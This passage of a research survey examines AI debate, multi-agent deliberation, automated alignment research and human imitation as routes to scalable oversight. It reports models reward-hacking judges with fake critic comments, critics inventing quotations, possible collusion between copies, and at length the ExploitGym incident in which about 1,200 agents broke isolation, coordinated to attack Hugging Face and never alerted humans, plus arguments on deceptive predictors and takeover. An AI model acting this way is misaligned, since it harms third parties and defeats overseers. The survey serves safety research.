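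Honest provers also need to know the answers to all their subclaims, and the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. Part of the extra computation grows as 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee holds on average over many questions and assumes that training finds the right equilibrium. If Alice can find only an unstable argument, she loses even when she is right. A July 2026 version corrected the original main theorem, whose definition of stability did not work.

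*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later gave a simpler method for the same kinds of problems, with a guarantee for every individual question. Bob can object that Alice's argument is too fragile, and she loses if he is right, or he can pick a subclaim to examine. In the example of the 90 studies, if Alice is lying about the majority, a study picked at random from her 60 has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. With d levels, Bob's chance of exposing a lie is at least one in ρᵈ, so the debaters may have to repeat the debate about ρᵈ times.

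With ρ = 4, three levels take about 64 debates, whereas checking every subclaim in a tree with 99 subclaims at each step would take 970,299. Ten levels would take about a million debates, each ending with a question for the judge. At a minute per question, one person would need more than eight working years to answer them all. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it only asks for human judgments and uses no information about how people reach them.

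### Tests with people and models as judges

Many of the early successes came from experiments in which the debaters had read a text and the judge had not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found in this setting that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, where a single AI adviser argues to the judge, judges became less accurate as the adviser became stronger. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in this work sided with the lone adviser about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge and still found that stronger debaters made it more accurate.

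These debaters could quote passages that the judge could not otherwise see, so some of the benefit came from extra evidence. Fast copies of a person would often have the same evidence as the judge and more time to think about it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran the newest large test of debate with people, which involved 507 participants across five experiments. Each participant chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject. About half started with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. In the main experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, then each argued for one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the participant chose again.

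Debate helped people correct mistakes, raising their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though that is not far above the 50% they would get by tossing a coin. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3%. In a separate group that questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

The same debates had very different effects on AI judges:

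| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the subject, it was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after. The debate seems to have given it more material for defending that belief.

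In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied what makes debate succeed or fail. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. The study scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five debater-judge pairs tested and made no difference in the other two.

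In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges checked less when they had a critic. One of these judges, a smaller OpenAI model, did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that both conditions would matter, since a judge has little to gain from a second opinion that is no better than its own or from a good one that it doesn't use.

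Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, not from further rebuttals. This is disappointing for a theory in which each extra exchange lets the judge settle harder questions. But the tests used models that had not been trained to debate, so they don't show what skilled debaters could do with more rounds.

### Training the debaters to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's opinion was the only measure of success during training, and the researchers used the true answers only to check how well the training worked.

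Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began to write fake comments from the judge or from a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them before training was a third complete.

With a second copy acting as critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the true answers provided the reward. The peak rose only slightly, but accuracy also stayed high as training continued. This matters more in practice because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

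Training did not make the critic reliably honest. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because length impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, and they think debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge unless the rules prevent it. When they rewarded a critic specifically for persuading the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, even though it could learn to recognise correct solutions itself.

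### When the debaters pull further ahead

Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which had to decide without hidden reasoning and in fewer than 50 words. Training went wrong sooner with this judge. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the first debater reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge, even though both debaters became more aggressive. So an extra round can help when training has made the debaters good at misleading a weak judge, though it added little in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

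A very weak judge may do better if the two sides cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step before a judge decided. For one pair of advisers, this gave the weakest judges 6.3% higher accuracy than debate, while stronger judges did about 3% better with debate. Cooperation removes the opponent who has an incentive to expose mistakes, so it seems risky when advisers might be dishonest.

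A critic must be better than the judge to be of any use, but a larger gap between them also makes it harder for the judge to check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues report that, of the four oversight games Engels and colleagues compared in 2025, debate worked best at a given gap, but every method worked less well as the supervised AI became stronger.

These experiments varied how capable the judges or debaters were, but none varied the debaters' speed. A fast copy of a person might be no cleverer than the judge, and its explanations might be easier to follow than those of a superhuman AI. But it could spend days preparing each statement while the judge thinks for a few minutes. If it also has a good imitation of the judge, it can test hundreds of versions on the imitation and use the one that works best. Irving and colleagues hoped that short statements would make this manipulation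 difficult, and that the opponent would point it out.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

That hope depends on the opponent wanting to win. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but since nobody could define honesty in advance, the debaters might tell consistent lies and share the reward. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, they have no reward to share, even over repeated games, because no agreement between them can raise their combined score.

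The argument for having copies check one another fails if the copies care about something besides the score. Two copies of a model with the same hidden goal could ignore each other's lies without discussing it. A capable enough pair might also break into the scoring system and record a win for both. One proposed defence is to let each copy read the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to notice, though not necessarily easy to prove to a judge.

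Kenton and colleagues told the first debater to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Training largely overrode the first instruction, and the model's accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. But the critic went on inventing errors. This was a mild test of bad intentions because the debaters were following a prompt, and a goal acquired during training might be much harder to override.

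Copies can also fail together without bad intentions. If neither copy of the surveyor can recognise a certain kind of damp, neither will mention it, and a judge who is a third copy won't ask about it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between the mistakes of AI judges copied from one model. On one benchmark, it was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. By the formula for averaging correlated estimates, an unlimited number of Qwen3 copies would be worth barely more than one independent judge, and an unlimited number of MiniMax copies about one and a half.

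*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also found that juries of models from different families did worse than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. Voting helped the people in Carro and colleagues' experiments much more, perhaps because people differ more from one another than these models do.

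A mistake that only the judge makes can be just as harmful. If both debaters know that the judge will never give up a false belief, the winning answer is the one that fits that belief, and they may both give it. The transcript then looks like agreement between two experts.

Operators of fast copies would also be tempted to replace the human judge with a model. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict people's verdicts and comparing its verdicts with real ones on a sample of debates. A model judge could keep up with fast debaters, but the debaters would learn to exploit any difference between the model and a real person that helped them win.

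## What happens when many language models deliberate together

If a judge is too slow, operators could remove it and let the copies discuss a question until they agree. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, although the copies don't have to defend a side. Most of the evidence on it comes from language models, because they are the only deliberators anyone can yet copy by the thousand.

### Answer, read, revise

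In the standard experiment, several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again, usually for two or three rounds. If they still disagree, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) tested groups of debating copies of a language model on six tests of reasoning and factual knowledge, including one on choosing chess moves. The groups did better than a single copy, even when the single copy reasoned step by step or criticised its own first answer. They were also less likely to state false facts about which the model was unsure. If one copy invents a mathematician's birthday, the others will probably invent different ones, and the disagreement suggests that all of them are guessing.

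But three copies answering in three rounds produce nine answers, and nine answers can be more useful than one even if the copies never communicate. Later researchers therefore compared discussion with voting alone.

### Discussion against a vote

*Debate or Vote* (2025) found that voting accounts for most of the improvement that earlier work had credited to discussion. Across seven tests, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 72% of the time on its own and 77% of the time when several copies took a majority vote without discussion. Voting raised a second model's accuracy from 62% to 72%.

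*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared discussion with voting, using the same number of answers for each. Three small models that discussed a question for three rounds beat a single model by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics problems, 6.6 on exam questions from many subjects and 5.7 on common-sense questions. But they did no better than a majority vote among nine separate answers, and they took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens because they had to reread one another's answers in every round. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) likewise reports that discussion beat voting only slightly on average, with many of its wins and losses cancelling out.

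A simple example shows how discussion can waste information. Suppose nine copies of a language model answer a yes-or-no question, each with an independent 60% chance of being right. A majority vote is then right 73% of the time. Now suppose that instead of voting, each copy repeatedly adopts an answer picked at random from the previous round, until all nine agree. This leaves the expected share of right answers at 60%, so the group ends up agreeing on the right answer only 60% of the time. Discussion can beat the vote only if more copies switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

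Copies of one model tend to find the same questions hard, so a majority vote is more accurate than a single copy on questions they usually get right and less accurate on the rest. For example, if each copy has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 27% of the time.

Discussion beat majority voting in *MADIAVE* (2025), where copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to infer product features that a listing implied but did not state. Two copies discussing over five rounds were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a majority vote using the same ten calls to the model and 85.7% for a single answer. Larger teams with fewer rounds did slightly worse. Discussion may help with this task because a copy that has overlooked a detail can go back to the listing and check.

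The accuracy figures come from models trained to answer questions, so they don't show how much faithful copies of people would gain from talking. The arithmetic applies to both the models and the copies, because it depends only on how often the participants are right and how they respond to one another.

### Going along with the group

Discussion can also spread mistakes. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) lists among its known weaknesses that agents may settle on a wrong answer under social pressure.

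Such conformity can be reasonable for each copy. Suppose a copy has answered "yes" to a question and sees that three others have answered "no". If each copy independently has a 60% chance of being right, each answer shifts the odds in its favour by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The copy's own "yes" cancels one "no", and the remaining two make the odds 1.5², or 2.25, to 1 in favour of "no", so the copy should change its mind.

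But if two of the three had adopted the third's answer in the previous round, the three answers provide no more evidence than one. The odds are then even, and the copy has no reason to switch. If it counts them as three anyway, it becomes the fourth to say "no", and the next reader sees an even larger majority. A single mistake can take over a group this way even if the members' only carelessness is failing to ask where the others' opinions came from.

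The teams in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* were less easily misled. Models corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, mostly in the first exchange. When the majority was wrong after the first round, teams of different models overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. This supports the worry that copies give one another poor second opinions. It also fits an earlier finding by Du and colleagues that discussion helps most when the first answers are wrong in different ways.

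Faithful imitators of people would probably have the same problem, since people also go along with groups. Copies of a single person would also vary less than the members of almost any human committee. Copying several people with different training would help, if they did not all defer to the first speaker.

### Conventions that no single agent prefers

Groups can also develop preferences that none of their members had at the start. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery and colleagues (2024) had agents meet repeatedly in pairs and each choose a label, succeeding if their labels matched. Shared conventions appeared even though each agent remembered only its own recent meetings and could not see the whole population. In some cases, the population moved towards one particular label even though the agents showed no preference on their first choice.

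A small calculation shows how this could happen. Let x be the share of agents using label A, with everyone else using B. After a mismatch, suppose an A user switches with probability a and a B user with probability b. If every agent meets one other in each round, the share using A in the next round is

x + x(1 − x)(b − a)

on average. Suppose agents give up B slightly more readily than A, with b = 0.30 and a = 0.25. A population that starts evenly split will have about 99% of its members using A after a hundred rounds. Anyone who tested a single agent on its first choice would see a fair coin, because the difference shows up only in how agents react to disagreement.

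Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in their experiments to the different memories that agents built up from their meetings. They found the same effect in models without fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These models are trained mainly to predict text that people wrote, so the result is more relevant to human imitators than most of the evidence here. Human groups also form conventions, and a population of faithful copies might form the ones that people would. But a developer could compare each copy with its original on thousands of separate questions and still not know which conventions the population would form.

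The choice between two labels is harmless, but a population of models could settle in the same way on what counts as finishing a job, or on which problems are worth mentioning to an overseer.

### Five researchers and a leaderboard

Groups of agents now also do research, and conversation is only part of that work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of agents that tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

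Each team had five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. After four other agents had surveyed earlier research, the five worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it, and submitted the code to a monitor that looked for cheating. The agent could then train the small model for about half an hour and receive a score. The agents posted their results to a shared forum and leaderboard, where they could read and extend each other's code. Every attempt began in a fresh session with a file of notes on previous attempts, so the agents worked a little like the players in Ought's relay.

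The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, an improvement from 40% to 85% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of several tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies n fractions together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and none on another would therefore score zero overall, while an ordinary average would give it 40%.

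The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, they closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison used 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

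The researchers had to submit their ideas without trying them out, while the agents could test about 150 methods per failure and keep the best. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top-scoring one would typically appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The success on the unseen test shows that the improvement wasn't only luck.

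It is less clear how much the agents gained from working together. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a team working on sycophancy, the share of the gap it closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but they ran each version only once. The agents' methods also became less varied. On sycophancy, 98% used the same basic technique, as did 95% on power-seeking. Starting five agents with different ideas supplied by human researchers did not improve the results.

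In this setting, the lack of variety did little visible harm, because every agent could see which methods scored well. The team working on jailbreaks, for example, switched its main technique when a different one began to score better. A group that couldn't see scores would not have had that reason to switch.

Even with one, the agents could improve only what the tests measured. The best methods made the small models somewhat worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in half of them. The safeguard against lost abilities missed this because its sample was too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

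Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. A weaker model can therefore help align a stronger one, at least when an automated test defines success. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to "well-characterized failures", for which they think automated research may soon be practical.

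None of these agents was imitating a person, so the study shows what trained agents can do with a measurable goal. It gives no direct evidence that copies of trustworthy researchers would do the same or would leave the scoring alone.

### When nobody can check the answer

In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul argues that automating "number-go-up" tasks, which have an easily verified numerical score, would still leave people to choose which numbers matter. For instance, it is hard today to put a number on whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models.

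*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them. Models then predicted which proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers would have agreed an estimated 77% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 45% and 55%, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

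Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. This implies that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. Research groups most often face this second kind of choice. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question. Eighteen pairs are too few to be sure.

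People also disagreed about the proposals, and discussion seems to have helped them agree. Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time. Afterward, the preferences they held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Pressure from a partner can't easily explain the rise, because the two pairs hadn't spoken to each other. Some of the rise came from dropping the less confident judgments, and some of the original disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal.

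TASTE gives some support to the idea of copying people, although agreement among experts doesn't prove them right, since the whole field might share a mistaken preference. Faithful copies of these researchers would start with better judgment about unmeasurable questions than the models tested, which could help a project that lacks it. The copies might also gain from discussion as the originals did, but copies of one researcher would have fewer disagreements to discuss.

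Models do much better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave them a fixed research problem and had them design experiments one after another, while a separate agent wrote the code. The test measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best human expert's score. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that earlier Anthropic agents had also outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Those agents could also run experiments and try again.

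*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested judgment without feedback on a larger scale. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and the study compared them with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Published papers are an imperfect standard, since a good idea may go unpublished for years.

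A team of fast copies might therefore become very good at reaching goals while remaining mediocre at choosing them. More copies and more speed would widen this gap, because each extra experiment makes the team better at reaching goals but may not help it choose them.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, a much larger group formed without anyone's permission. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra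 and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its problems cannot be solved in the way the instructions require. Many agents given one of these problems looked for a way to cheat, and one of them posted a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had sent nearly 1,200 messages.

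The agents soon worked out the answers they needed to submit. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer reached by cheating. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting those answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past the nonexistent check. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about how the scoring worked.

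The same group corrected other mistakes quickly. When agents noticed that their computing environments sometimes restarted, one blamed a lack of memory, and another predicted when the next restart would come. Both theories lost support when later restarts contradicted them. The agents got no such evidence about the scorer, because each agent stopped running when it submitted its answer. Their messages could therefore repeat the false belief but not test it. A group of faithful human copies that had all read the same paper could get stuck on a false belief in the same way.

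### How the group organised itself

The agents formed an organisation that nobody had designed. The agent that had posted the first message handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

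Conventions spread much as they had in the experiments by Ashery and colleagues. One agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. Another had the same idea about five hours later, and other agents copied it. By 13 July, agents had sent more than 19,000 messages through mailboxes. They also developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

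Many agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the results. Agents with little budget left were the main candidates, and the coordinator assigned other agents to recruit them. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had little left to lose and that the result would help hundreds. The volunteer appears to have gone ahead with the experiment.

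Such sacrifices let the group learn things about the test that no member could have learned alone. HCH is meant to get the same benefit from short-lived copies, but here the copies used it to cheat. Sharing freely and keeping promises, which would be virtues in a group with a good purpose, made this group more effective at cheating.

### Why they joined, and why nobody raised the alarm

At first, about 20% of the active agents took part in the attack. After one agent showed that it could get into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed the result, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during that period took part.

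Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Of these, 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Twenty-five joined partly because they were directly assigned to, and 21 partly to help the group. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped that someone would find something useful.

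The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another avoided actions that might have damaged Hugging Face's systems, though it kept using stolen access. A third asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. So the group's rules could restrain its members when an agent objected, but hardly any agents objected to the attack itself.

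No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some treated the message board as the proper authority and reported problems there.

If each of the 700 attackers had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. None did, which suggests that each agent was very unlikely to report, or that the agents' decisions were far from independent. Both are plausible, because about 95% of the agents were copies of a single unreleased model. Differences among the members of a large human organisation give it some protection, since one person with unusual scruples may be enough to expose a crime. Running more copies of one model adds much less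 of this protection.

Wijk and colleagues could not read all the transcripts themselves, so their findings relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Most of the remaining 5% of the group also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them.

The incident is better evidence about trained agents than about copies of people. OpenAI had trained these models to complete tasks and, according to one researcher there, to collaborate with other agents in some cases. Some of their loyalty to strangers may come from that training. A faithful copy of an ordinary person might care much less about passing a test, and would probably think it absurd to die for a stranger's score.

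Even so, two of the conditions would carry over to copies of people. They would have thousands of near-identical peers, and they could talk to those peers far more easily than to anyone outside. If 700 colleagues had joined in a crime, every copy might report it or every copy might stay silent, depending on what the original person would have done. The developers could not learn which to expect by studying a record of that person working alone at a keyboard.

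## How accurate the imitation has to be

If a copy matched a person exactly, its developers could predict how it would behave among 700 colleagues by asking how the person would. Exact copies would also avoid a problem with most other ways of training AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted much of Christiano's plan, thought this was the most interesting idea in it.

### What an exact copy would avoid

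Yudkowsky calls the problem "X-and-only-X". Developers want a program that does some job, X, and has no hidden purpose. They can usually test whether it does X, but they have no simple test for a hidden purpose. In his example, someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program on scrambled cubes and count the moves. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals, which would not show up in a score based on solved cubes.

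A careful team has to solve several problems of this kind that a careless team can skip by training only on the score. Yudkowsky thought solving them could easily add two years to the careful team's work.

An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would write the same program the programmer would have written, so the program would contain a hidden transmitter only if the programmer would have put one there. Yudkowsky was willing to trust some people a great deal on this basis, and named Christiano as someone he could accept giving "the keys to the universe" to.

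Christiano agreed that exact imitation would avoid the problem, but he didn't think it was plausible and his plan didn't depend on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer could inspect each agent's reasoning for hidden purposes, and that developers could search for the situations where an agent was most likely to do harm. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely give up on the plan.

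The two men also agreed that imitating a person exactly is harder than surpassing one. A program that beats the Go master Shusaku is easier to build than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, a program that could imitate a person perfectly for a day would probably be smarter than any human. Yudkowsky concluded that less careful developers could build dangerous AI before anyone could build the imitator, and that whoever did build it would have to trust a very powerful system to imitate the person honestly.

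### How quickly safety fades with error

Some errors matter much more than others. Yudkowsky thought a copy exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent would be nearly as safe as Christiano. A copy that merely passed for human in conversation could still have any harmful purpose that people can't detect. Measuring how far the copy's outputs differ from the person's wouldn't help much, because a clever adversary could do great damage with a small change.

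The second version of Cohen's plan, in which the copy defers to living people when it is unsure, limits error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A simple case shows what this limit allows. Imagine a copy that does what the person would do with probability 1 − δ, and otherwise does something the person would never do. Its divergence from the person is

KL(person ‖ copy) = −ln(1 − δ) ≈ δ

If a copy betrays once per million actions, the divergence is only about 0.000001, but these rare betrayals add up when many copies act. The divergence is so low because it depends on how much probability the copy gives to things the person does, and it barely changes when the copy gives a little probability to things the person never does.

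Comparing the copy with real people would expose such betrayals very slowly. Yudkowsky imagined a bureaucracy of copies that send a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor that needs to corrupt a billion of them, or one in a million. To do this, it has to take a millionth of the probability away from the honest messages. Each comparison with a real person therefore reduces its odds, relative to an honest predictor, by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁶. After n comparisons the factor is

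(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

Seven million comparisons reduce the odds by a factor of about 1,100. Yudkowsky doubled the number to 14 million, because some predictors in a large collection would get lucky. If each comparison requires a person to think for a day, the total is about 38,000 years. Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method could eliminate each bad predictor with a small, fixed number of comparisons, though he had not worked one out.

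His main answer was that an imitation can be poor in most respects as long as it contains no harmful optimization. A copy that forgets appointments and makes arithmetic mistakes would do its job badly, but it wouldn't be scheming. Cohen likewise argued that an imitator with slightly wrong values would still care whether people lived, because total indifference would be a huge error and easy to correct from the data. These answers deal well with accidental errors, but they don't cover a predictor that is deliberately accurate until betrayal becomes worthwhile. Whether they are enough depends largely on whether training would ever produce such a predictor.

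### Whether dangerous AI would come first

In the discussion under the 2019 proposal, Wei Dai challenged Cohen on timing, arguing that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target than an AI as capable as a person and needs expensive data about particular people. An imitator has to copy even quirks that matter to neither safety nor usefulness, because nobody knows which parts of a mind it can leave out, whereas an AI with its own goal can ignore whatever doesn't affect that goal. Dai also pointed out that programs trained by trial and error reached human level in multiplayer video games before any imitator did.

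Cohen replied that an AI trying to take over the world would also need an excellent model of people, to anticipate how they would respond to its plans and which tricks they would see through. Cohen supposed that an AI needs h steps of experience to predict people well and d more to take over. It would then become dangerous after h + d steps, while an imitator would be ready after about h. Cohen expected d to be much smaller than h, so the imitator's lead would be short. Cohen thought video games were a poor guide because a program can assume that the other players think much as it does.

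Dai accepted for the sake of argument that both the imitator and a hostile AI would need to understand human strategy. But the imitator would also need to get human values right, whereas the hostile AI would only need to know that people would oppose it. Dai also suspected that an AI could work out how to kill everyone without understanding people very well.

AI capability has since advanced further than imitation in at least some fields. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, but nobody has a program that can stand in for a particular mathematician. This supports Dai's view that imitation is the smaller target, but it doesn't settle how well an AI must understand people to overpower them, the question Cohen's h and d concern.

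### A planner inside the imitator

A program that imitates someone planning a journey has to do some planning itself. Critics of imitation fear that this ability could become an inner optimizer, which uses the imitator to reach goals that no human had. Cohen and Hutter note that an imitator that took over the world would be imitating humans very badly, and then answer six arguments for this concern. They paraphrased the arguments, and two of the original writers had offered theirs only as possibilities.

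Four of the answers are fairly short:

- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person's planning can plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but a plan does nothing until something carries it out. If the imitator works out which emails a person would send to order computer parts, it has made a prediction, and no emails have gone out.
- David Krueger suggested that "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data rule it out, since no office worker has ever seized control of the world to make sure of finishing a spreadsheet.
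- Gwern Branwen wrote a story in which a text imitator decides that it is reading the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would work, so an imitator of human authors wouldn't either.
- Christiano proposed that a predictor might take seriously the idea that distant intelligent beings were broadcasting its data, and would slip in harmful "mistakes" at a useful moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that any such theory contains a simpler one, which produces the same data without the beings.

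The reply does not answer one version of Krueger's argument. In the discussion with Cohen, Krueger suggested that a neural network might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the human limits on planning. The data would eventually correct it, but it could be dangerous in the meantime. Branwen's story raises a different difficulty. The reply assumes that humans wrote all the text, but a model trained on the internet also learns from text that AI wrote.

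### The part that directs attention

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a good predictor may have to choose what to think about. The part that makes this choice has the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, so this part might try to take control of humanity's resources to predict better.

Cohen and Hutter call this part a subagent and ask what it would believe about its own actions. It could believe that its choices affect only the calculation in progress, which ends when the prediction comes out, or that they also affect the Earth through the computer running the calculation. Both theories fit everything the subagent has seen, because engineers build computers whose calculations don't disturb their surroundings. The first theory is much simpler, so a subagent that prefers simple explanations will believe it and have no reason to look for ways to influence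 the world.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the second theory requires extra knowledge, even though the subagent must already know a great deal about the Earth, which includes its computer, in order to predict people. Knowing the Earth means knowing what the computer does, but an agent making a choice needs to know what would happen if the computer did something else. The subagent would have to add that knowledge, and nothing in its experience would reward it for doing so.

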